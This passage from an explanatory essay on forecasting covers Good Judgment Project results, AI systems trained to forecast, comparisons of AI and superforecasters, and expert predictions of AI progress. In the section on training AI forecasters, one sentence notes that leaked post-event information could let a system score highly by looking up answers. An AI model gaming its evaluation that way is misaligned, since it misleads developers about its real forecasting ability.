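| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
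| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Someone who gave every possible answer the same probability would have scored 0.53 that year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as people working alone were in its last week. Training made little difference to people already in teams, perhaps because teammates corrected the mistakes that training is meant to prevent.

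The superforecasters' scores did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if the first year's results had been merely luck. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the project's 2015 report on these teams, found the same thing two years in a row. Individual rankings were less stable. *Book Review* (2016), Slate Star Codex's review of *Superforecasting*, gives a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next, and says that about 70% of the first superforecasters kept their status.

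With a correlation of 0.65, a top group should normally lose about a third of its lead the following year. The superforecasters kept theirs, so the elite teams probably made them better. But all 60 top performers joined elite teams, and there was no randomised control group of similar forecasters who carried on as before, so nobody knows how well they would have done otherwise. The 2015 report concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created", but the data don't show how large each part is.

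### Does training remove bias, add information or reduce noise?

Training might improve forecasts by correcting a consistent error, by helping people find more evidence, or by making their judgments less erratic. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a model to separate these effects and explains it with a coin game. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the chance that both tosses land heads. Their expected Brier scores, here on the modern scale, depend on what they know and how they use it.

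| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows neither toss | Always 25% | 0.1875 |
| Knows the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Knows the first toss, but thinks that the coin lands heads 60% of the time | 0% or 60% | 0.13 |
| Knows the first toss, but mistakes an unrelated toss for the second | 0% or 100% | 0.25 |

Learning the first toss adds information and improves the score. The third forecaster has a bias, which makes the forecasts too high on average but worsens the score only slightly here. The fourth has no bias, because the forecasts still average 25%, but the unrelated toss adds noise, which is variation that has nothing to do with the outcome. The fourth forecaster's score is therefore double the second's, and worse than that of someone who knows nothing.

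Real forecasters don't reveal which evidence they used, so the model has to infer it. It assumes that an event happens if the total of all the relevant evidence, Z*, is above zero. A forecaster has an impression of that total, Z, and turns it into a probability. The three quantities are then

bias = mean(Z) − mean(Z*),

information = Cov(Z, Z*),

noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*).

The covariance, Cov, measures how closely the forecaster's impression follows the true total. Any other variation in the impression counts as noise. The model also assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise, because otherwise they would correct for both and the three quantities would be impossible to tell apart.

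Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the tournament and found that training, teams and the grouping of top performers helped mainly by reducing noise. This was surprising for training, which the project had designed mainly to correct biases. *Forecasting Accuracy*, Entropic Thoughts' summary of the results, lists a small effect on noise for training and a large one for teamwork. Teamwork also added some information to short-term forecasts and removed some bias from long-term ones.

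A warning against neglecting base rates can reduce noise as well as bias. Ten people's forecasts will scatter less if they all start from the same base rate than if each starts from a different vivid story. Averaging forecasts also reduces noise, and Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averages work almost entirely in this way. Training may therefore help someone who forecasts alone more than an organisation that already averages many people's forecasts. Trained and untrained teams had similar scores in the second-year table, which is consistent with this.

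However, the model's "noise" category combines careless arithmetic, irrelevant news and the difficulty of turning a hunch into a number. The analysis also used the same tournament data as the original experiments, so it helps interpret their results but doesn't independently confirm them.

### How much is selection and effort?

A good deal of evidence supports the sceptical view that the project mostly found clever people who worked hard. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants and found that cognitive ability, political knowledge, time spent thinking and frequent updating all predicted accuracy. Superforecasters updated far more often, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. They also answered more questions, 95 compared with 61.

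Frequent updating improved scores because the tournament scored each person's standing forecast every day. Someone who said 40% in June and forgot about the question was still scored on 40% in August, even if the news had since made the answer clear. Some of the superforecasters' lead therefore came from paying attention, which is useful in practice but different from being able to predict events further ahead.

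Forecasters were assigned to the 45-minute course at random, so selection can't explain its effect. Extra effort might explain some of it, since trained forecasters updated more often in the first year. But training and teamwork still predicted better scores after Mellers and colleagues controlled for when people made their first forecast and how often they updated it. In the fourth year, trained forecasters reported spending 3.7 hours a week on the tournament, compared with 4.1 for those without training.

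People who returned for another year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, even though they had already received scores on dozens of questions. This fits poorly with the idea that feedback alone made meteorologists good forecasters. A political forecaster may get 50 scores a year on 50 unrelated subjects, which makes it hard to learn which habit caused which error.

Ability, motivation, practice and training together explained only 10–20% of the differences in accuracy between individuals. The rest includes luck and anything the project didn't measure. The results still suggest that an organisation that wants better forecasts should prioritise choosing people with good records, then letting them work together, then giving them an hour of training, which costs almost nothing.

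### Training an AI to forecast

AI systems offer a second test of whether forecasting can be trained, and developers can control the training much more closely. Developers start with a language model trained on text up to a certain date and collect questions about events after that date. The model reads news from before each event, reasons about it and states a probability, usually several times per question. A program rewards each attempt with a proper score, such as 1 minus the Brier score, and the training algorithm makes the reasoning behind the better attempts more likely.

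Suppose an event happened and a model's four attempts at forecasting it gave 40%, 60%, 80% and 90%. Their rewards are 0.64, 0.84, 0.96 and 0.99, so training on this question moves the model towards higher probabilities. Over thousands of questions, though, some events that looked equally likely will not happen. Because the score is proper, the model's average reward is highest when its probabilities match how often such events happen. A reward based on plain distance from the outcome would instead train it to give probabilities of 0% or 100%.

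An AI system can practise forecasting the same past event repeatedly, because a developer can restore an earlier version of it and give it only news from before the event, as Hindustan Times explains in an article on AI forecasters. A person who knows how an election ended can't practise this way. The main danger is that later information slips in, for example through a web page updated after the event, so that the system could score highly by looking up the answer.

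Many AI forecasters also use a "scaffold", a program that guides a general-purpose model through searches, sub-questions and repeated estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one that sent several AI agents to do research and produced a forecast with 212 sources in five minutes for $8. Metaculus gives its own bots standard instructions that resemble the advice in human training. It asks them to consider what will happen if nothing changes and to imagine how the question could resolve either way.

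It is hard to tell how much of the recent improvement comes from training specifically for forecasting. In early 2026, Metaculus ran 65 bots with the same instructions but different models. In all eight cases where it compared a model's standard version with one that reasoned for longer, the version that reasoned for longer did better. The best independent bots mostly used OpenAI's newest models. According to an earlier Metaculus estimate, cited by Astral Codex Ten, a good scaffold helps as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Forecasting methods help, but AI systems have also become better forecasters because they have become more capable in general, which resembles selecting more able people as much as training them.

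### Have AI systems caught up with the best humans?

ForecastBench is a benchmark that asks AI systems about events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can leak the answers. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that its system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on this benchmark. Eight months later, in July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported the same result for systems from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time (p = 0.41). For the other systems, the p-value was about 0.15. These tests can't prove equality, because they could miss a small difference.

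About the same time, Cassi's system overtook the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. AI systems had already matched them on questions that a computer generates from databases, such as share prices and economic statistics. The Institute considers the market questions a better test of judgment because they more often concern unusual events that lack a long series of data.

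Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters answered the questions only once, in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating, while new AI systems kept arriving. It adds that the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty, because AI systems now answer different questions from the ones people answered then. The Institute agrees that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the result, but its point about teams is strong, given how much teamwork mattered in the randomised experiments. One superforecaster, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, argues that if enough AI systems take the test, one will eventually pass by luck.

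A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* raised the opposite objection, that the benchmark favours the humans. It compares one AI system with the median of a group of superforecasters, and averaging removes noise.

Another problem with the market questions is that forecasters see the current price before they answer. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked the 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August and, after allowing for the number of tests, found none that clearly beat the price. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Their similar scores on these questions are therefore weak evidence about which would forecast better without seeing a price.

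Metaculus avoids the outdated baseline by hiring ten professional forecasters, called "Pros", to compete with bots on new questions. The Pros can see and discuss each other's forecasts, but the bots can't see them. The main score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for what happened to the Pros' probability. Zero means a tie, and −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. The last column shows whether the gap was statistically significant.

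| Season | Score of the best ten bots against the Pros | Clear lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The last two results are close to a tie. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported that, with 99 questions in the spring season, the uncertainty ranged from a lead of about 5 points for the Pros to a lead of about 2 points for the bots. These are team scores, however, and the best individual forecasters were still human. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) ranked everyone individually, and Pros took the first four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

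Meanwhile, an AI had won the Metaculus Cup, an open seasonal contest in which hundreds of people and bots forecast the same events, typically about fifty per season. On September 5, 2026, AI systems finished first, second and fifth. In early July, Metaculus users had given a bot a 15% chance of winning. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million.

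Fifty questions are too few to rank the leaders reliably. Only two of the ten best humans from the spring Cup, and only two bots, were also in the top ten when Astral Codex Ten checked the summer standings in July. The entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, either. Telling the Future, a newsletter whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. The Cup shows that a bot can compete with strong amateurs over a season, but the contests with the Pros are better evidence of how the best bots and humans compare.

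Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue against worrying about superintelligent AI in the near future, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. They think skilled people are already close to the limit of how well such events can be predicted. Only a clear and lasting AI lead would count against their prediction. They would expect a tie at this stage, but so would someone who thinks AI is about to move ahead.

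### Questions that the evidence doesn't cover

Almost all of this evidence, from the Good Judgment Project to the Metaculus Cup, comes from questions that people could settle within months. Skill does seem to extend somewhat further into the future. The 2015 report on superforecasters found that they could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But none of the experiments tested whether training helps with forecasts of ten years or more, where forecasters have hardly any feedback to learn from.

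Agreement between forecasters can't replace feedback on whether they were right. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems and a human superforecaster for the chance that the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. The AI systems gave 7% and 8.8%, and the superforecaster gave 5–10%. All three may be right, or they may have made the same mistake, since they tend to use similar methods and sources.

Many decisions also depend on conditional forecasts, such as how a new policy would affect crime. In a later article, Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The Institute is now studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change a single decision and see what happens, which they can't do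 with a real country.

The tournament's subject matter may also have shaped what counts as good technique. In politics, things usually stay as they are for the few months that a question is open. About two thirds of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus' spring 2026 contest resolved "no", and forecasters who remember this will do well. But expecting little change could mislead them about AI, where records fall every few months and there are few close precedents. Superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

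## How did experts and superforecasters asked in 2021 and 2022 do?

Two projects collected detailed forecasts of AI progress before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, offered prizes for predicting the best scores on four AI benchmarks. In 2022, superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about two of the same benchmarks, and about many other subjects, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT).

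### Steinhardt's contest

Steinhardt's research group opened its contest in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, and accepted entries until the end of September. Participants gave a probability distribution for the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. The third tested whether a system could recognise what was happening in short videos. The fourth, adversarial CIFAR-10, tested whether it could identify pictures altered to fool it.

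Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both above the forecasters' 90% ranges. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would miss two or more such ranges only about 5% of the time. The other two results were inside the ranges but somewhat in the tails, and progress on altered pictures was slower than expected.

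The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected it to reach 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so the 2022 result almost matched their forecast for 2025. Google published that result, from its Minerva model, on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. But the timing doesn't fully explain their error, because later scores were also far above their forecasts. The best score was 69.6% in June 2023 and 94.8% at the end of 2024. The 94.8% figure settled Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question on Metaculus.

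AI researchers would probably have done worse. Steinhardt was surprised that the forecast for 2025 was as high as 52%, and he believed most of his colleagues expected even slower progress. When the group first released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were too far beyond what AI could do. Alexander Wei, then one of Steinhardt's doctoral students, predicted a score of 30% by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. That month, a model from an OpenAI team led by Wei reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

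The paid forecasters may not have tried very hard. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, split among 60 to 70 people and four years of questions, or about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, guessed there was a 40% chance that a wider range would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. He thought the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even with a wider range.

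Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Its members were better paid and had better software, which let them enter any range they liked, but they made the same error. Minerva's 50.3% was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for the best MATH score in 2026.

### The second round

In July 2022, Steinhardt published personal forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the result on MATH, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the result on MMLU, 86.4%, was at the 66th, both fairly close to the middle. The crowd on Metaculus had made similar forecasts and did slightly better.

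Hypermind's forecasters did worst, although they had another month and could read Steinhardt's published reasoning. Their median for MMLU was 72.5% when Steinhardt wrote, and the result again fell far outside their range. Steinhardt had pointed out that combining the strengths of two existing models should be enough to reach 74.2%. On MATH, however, Hypermind's forecast was better than Steinhardt's, because its range was narrower and still contained the result.

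By then, the crowd forecast on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was too high. The last one displayed for June 2023 has a median of 76.3%, almost seven points above the result.

Steinhardt listed possible sources of improvement and estimated what each might add. For MATH, the list included training on more mathematical text, better ways of getting a model to reason step by step, and larger models. Steinhardt could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points, and the actual gain was about 19. Most of the listed improvements happened, but Steinhardt had forgotten that larger models would usually be trained on more data too.

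The XPT participants had forecast scores for 2024, which weren't yet known when Steinhardt made the comparison in 2023. In place of the actual results, Steinhardt used Metaculus forecasts for 2024, which had the benefit of an extra year's news. If a group's forecast is calibrated, the result has a 5% chance of exceeding its 95th percentile. Metaculus put that chance at about 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU for the superforecasters, and 15% and 30% for the AI experts. Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH in 2024 had almost the same median as the experts', 80.7% compared with 80%. But its 95th percentile was higher, at 97.5% instead of 95%, and Metaculus put the chance of exceeding it at only 7%. Steinhardt credits this to practice in calibration, since most beginners make their ranges too narrow.

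Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the XPT's AI experts, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind last. The ranking is weak evidence because it comes from two benchmarks and partly compares forecasts with other forecasts. It still changed Steinhardt's opinion of experts, whose guesses in casual conversation had seemed worse than those of the paid forecasters. He suspects that people think harder when they have to write down a number and might win money, and that experts who agree to forecast under these conditions may be better forecasters than those who don't.

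### How the XPT worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), the organisers' call for volunteers, announced questions about the next three years, the next ten, and thirty years or more. It also asked teams to write explanations that would persuade others to change their forecasts "in the right direction". The organisers hoped to learn whether people with opposing views could convince each other, and whether people who forecast the near future accurately had different views about the distant future from those who didn't.

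*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the results, describes the stages. Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts.

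The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030. Those prizes gave people little reason to be careful about 2100, so the organisers also offered two kinds of bonus, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One rewarded persuasive explanations, and the other rewarded accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts. The organisers could pay both without waiting decades, but it isn't yet clear how well either skill indicates accuracy about the distant future.

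About 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, compared with 51% of the experts. One participant recalled spending 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting more than a week for comments from teammates, most of whom were identified only by anonymous usernames. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

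At least on MATH, news changed the superforecasters' forecasts more than argument did. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for the best score in 2024 was 55%. Minerva reached 50% at about the time these forecasts were due, and the superforecasters' later forecasts were much higher. One participant cited the first results of Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The AI experts had given higher forecasts from the start, but Steinhardt notes that some may already have heard about Minerva. If so, part of their early advantage came from following the news more closely.

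Some of what forecasters were trying to predict had already happened inside a company but was still secret. A person who took part in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT later wrote that they had stayed out of the MMLU questions because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

The experts in the XPT were also not typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes risks from advanced AI seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts who volunteer for a tournament about human extinction may expect faster AI progress than their colleagues do. Some questions also had very few expert answers. Only five AI experts answered one question about artificial general intelligence, compared with around 30 superforecasters.

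### What it means to give an outcome 9.3%

By mid-2025, the organisers could settle 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group gave the actual outcomes of the main AI questions.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
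| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The figures in the first three rows are most naturally read as the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. Nobody asked the participants for the chance of one exact score, and any exact score, such as 87.3%, would have a probability close to zero.

Suppose a forecaster's 75th percentile for a benchmark was 85% and their 95th percentile was 95%. The actual best score is 90%, halfway between the two. If we draw a straight line between those points, the result is at the forecaster's 85th percentile, so the forecaster gave a 15% chance to a score of 90% or more.

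One way to do this for a group is to build a single forecast from the group's median percentiles and read the chance off that. The other is to work out each person's chance and average them. If three people gave chances of 2%, 5% and 60%, the average is 22%, although the median is 5%. Averaging may explain why the experts' figure for MATH is as high as 21.4% when their median 95th percentile was 95% and the best score at the end of 2024 was 94.8%. A different cut-off date for the score could also explain it.

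A calibrated forecaster's percentages should average about 50%, because the results should spread evenly over the percentiles of the forecasts. Higher percentages aren't always better. Someone who expected a perfect score on every benchmark would have given a 100% chance to every result being at least as high as it was, and would have been a terrible forecaster. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY is close to ideal, because the result landed only slightly above the middle of their forecast. Their figures for MATH and MMLU put the results near the 75th percentile, so those forecasts were too low, but not by a lot.

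The superforecasters did clearly worse. The chances they gave on the three benchmarks averaged 12%, compared with 30% for the experts. If each group were one calibrated forecaster and the benchmarks were independent, an average of 12% or lower would occur less than 1% of the time, and an average of 30% or lower about 12% of the time. The benchmarks are not independent, since a single strong model can set the record on all three, so luck could have played a larger role in both misses than this calculation implies. Even so, luck alone might explain the experts' error but probably not the superforecasters'.

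### The gold medal

The last AI question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Google and OpenAI models that reached gold in July 2025 had the same time limit as the contestants, two sessions of four and a half hours. They had no internet access or software tools, and they wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Each solved five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. A year earlier, a more specialised Google system had scored 28 points and needed more time.

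The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing the models directly with the students. A contestant who could make many attempts and submit only the best one, for example, would find the Olympiad much easier, and the companies had not announced their methods in advance. These are fair objections to saying that the models were as good as a particular student, but they matter less for the forecasts, because few people in 2022 expected an AI to write five correct proofs by 2025 under any such conditions. Traders on prediction markets still considered gold unlikely shortly before the contest.

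This question was about whether something would happen by a certain date, so the usual scoring rules apply directly. The log penalty below uses base-2 logarithms, so it rises by one bit each time a forecaster halves the probability they gave to what happened.

| Forecast | Probability of gold | Brier score | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 5.4 bits |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 3.5 bits |
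| Coin toss | 50% | 0.25 | 1 bit |

Both groups did badly, and their Brier scores are almost the same. But their log penalties differ by 1.9 bits, because the experts gave gold almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

If no AI had won gold, the superforecasters would have scored better than the experts, but only by about 0.1 bits. Under either scoring rule, the experts' 8.6% was the better forecast if the real chance, given what people could know in 2022, was above about 5%. A single gold-medal result isn't enough to determine that chance, especially since both models would have won silver with one point fewer.

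The Olympiad question also deserves less weight than the benchmark questions, which had fixed dates. If the models had fallen short, it would have stayed open, and the superforecasters would have received no credit yet for their doubts. Including it lowers the superforecasters' average on AI from 12% to 9.7% and the experts' from 30% to 24.6%, so the experts are well ahead either way.

### The other questions

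The experts' lead disappears over all the resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups in the XPT were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the gap is like that between the median forecaster and one who beats 57% of the field. The comparison was fair to the experts because it counted their forecasts in their own fields.

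Green technology helped to even things out. The table gives each group's median forecast for 2024.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in tonnes | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

Both groups were much too optimistic about the two green technologies. On carbon capture, the superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times the actual figure and the experts' was 60 times. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both AI and green technology. This made them less accurate about AI, which moved quickly, and more accurate about the two green technologies, which didn't. The groups can therefore have equal average accuracy over 38 questions and still differ greatly on a single subject.

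The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either one. Many of the questions suited both baselines, because they were about unlikely events that didn't happen, including some on weapons, or about quantities that move slowly. "No change" would have done very badly on MATH, though. The Institute also notes that both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. Only about 3% of participants would be expected to do that badly.

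The group's median forecast in the XPT was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual superforecasters and experts were, which on a bell curve would put it ahead of roughly 84% of them. There is weak evidence that it beat a forecast of "no change", but it didn't beat a forecast that the trend would continue.

Taking the median could not correct mistakes that most participants shared. Both groups' median forecasts for hydrogen were at least $3 too low, and the experts' final median forecast for the 2024 MATH score was 80%, about 15 points below the best score at the end of that year.

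## How did the surveys and expert panels of 2023 to 2026 do?

The XPT had few AI experts, and many of its experts had ties to a movement concerned about the risks of advanced AI. Two other projects have surveyed larger and more varied groups. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI collects quick estimates from AI researchers, and its biggest edition included thousands of them. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks the same few hundred people new questions about once a month and has them explain their answers.

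### Asking AI researchers by email

Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts has led the Expert Survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2022 edition, the team invited people who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. In October 2023 it also invited authors from four more publication venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15% according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

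The December 2024 edition went to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, or 10%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. The team removed replies from people it had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580. AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

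A low response rate matters if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. To reduce this problem, the team paid respondents, sent many reminders and described the topic vaguely as "the future of AI progress". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that expert surveys may still attract too many researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. But the gaps that the survey team knows about would bias the sample in the opposite direction. In 2023, people with a first degree from Asia were less likely than average to reply, and those who did expected human-level AI sooner. The 2024 sample probably had too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the survey draws on.

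The survey takes about 15 minutes. In 2023 each person answered questions about four tasks from a list of 39, which included folding laundry, writing a bestselling novel and replicating a machine-learning paper. They estimated when each task would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded labs could build a system to do it in less than a year if it chose to. Half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The other half gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

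The team then fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. For each task, it reports the year when the average curve reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgment. A small change in opinion can also move the reported date a long way. Suppose that 51% of respondents are sure a task will be feasible within 10 years and 49% are sure it will take more than 40. The average curve passes 50% within 10 years. If two in every hundred respondents move from the first group to the second, it stays below 50% for more than 40 years. Real answers are less extreme, but the date can still shift considerably when researchers disagree this much.

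The format of the question also affects the answers. In 2023 the survey asked when machines would outperform humans at every task. People who gave dates for fixed probabilities put the 50% point 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed dates put it 34 years away. The team combines the two formats, which gives a date in between.

### Famous problems in mathematics

One of the 39 tasks was to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute listed seven such problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. VentureBeat reported that the 50% date in the survey's 2023 edition was 27 years away, or about 2050. In the December 2024 edition it was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

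In September 2026, 21 months after the researchers gave their answers, an OpenAI system solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Under the survey's definition, a task is feasible once a lab could build a system for it within a year, so this one was arguably feasible by late 2025.

How good the forecast was depends on how much probability the researchers gave to a solution this early, because an event can come before its 50% date even when the forecast was good. If the yearly chance is constant and adds up to 50% over 30 years, the chance for the first 21 months is about 4%. The researchers' curves had other shapes, but a 4% forecast would have a log penalty of 4.7 bits, between the penalties of the XPT's experts and superforecasters on the Olympiad gold medal. The format of the question can't explain the error either, because halving the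 30 years would still leave 15, far more than 21 months.

Survey respondents also greatly underestimated how quickly AI would progress in ordinary mathematical research. In 2023 they gave AI a 50% chance of being able to prove theorems that a top journal would publish within 22 years, or by about 2045. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

Almost nobody outside the survey expected this either. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few who did. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called it "pure fantasy". Todd had argued in a March 2025 article that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, yet he gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027.

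### The survey's other milestones

The researchers were closer on some practical tasks. In 2023 they gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a website that processes payments, or fine-tune a language model, without human help. Given how much software work the strongest models could do by late 2026, AI probably reached these milestones on time or early.

Earlier respondents seem to have been too optimistic about many other tasks. The 2016 edition asked about 18 tasks that the later editions repeated, and the later respondents gave later dates for 15 of them. They did the same for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants. People often push a date back when a milestone is behind schedule, so these revisions suggest that progress in several areas was slower than researchers expected in 2016. The revisions are only indirect evidence, since different people answered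 each time.

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's release, the dates instead moved earlier. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both editions, 21 got earlier dates and 11 got later ones. On average, the 50% date for these tasks moved one year earlier, while the date for outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier.

Nobody has calculated a proper score for the survey's 39 tasks, and doing so would be difficult because nobody was appointed to decide when a task became feasible. The organisers also kept all of the 2016 tasks on the list, even if they thought AI could already do them, so some of the reported dates may be in the future for tasks that were already feasible. The Millennium problem is unusual because its outcome is so clear.

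### How LEAP works

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the XPT, launched LEAP in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts whom policymakers might consult. They include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions, and the organisers weight the public's answers to match the US population.

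The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, about three times as long as the Expert Survey takes. For a question about a quantity, such as a benchmark score, they give 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the organisers report the median of the 50th percentiles. Murphy and colleagues estimate that about half of the spread in LEAP forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and the rest from disagreement between experts.

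The table compares some of the panel's forecasts with what had happened by autumn 2026. The revenue forecast comes from the superforecasters and the others from the experts.

| Question | Median forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
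| Chance that AI solves a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helps to | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Solved in September 2026 |
| Longest 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
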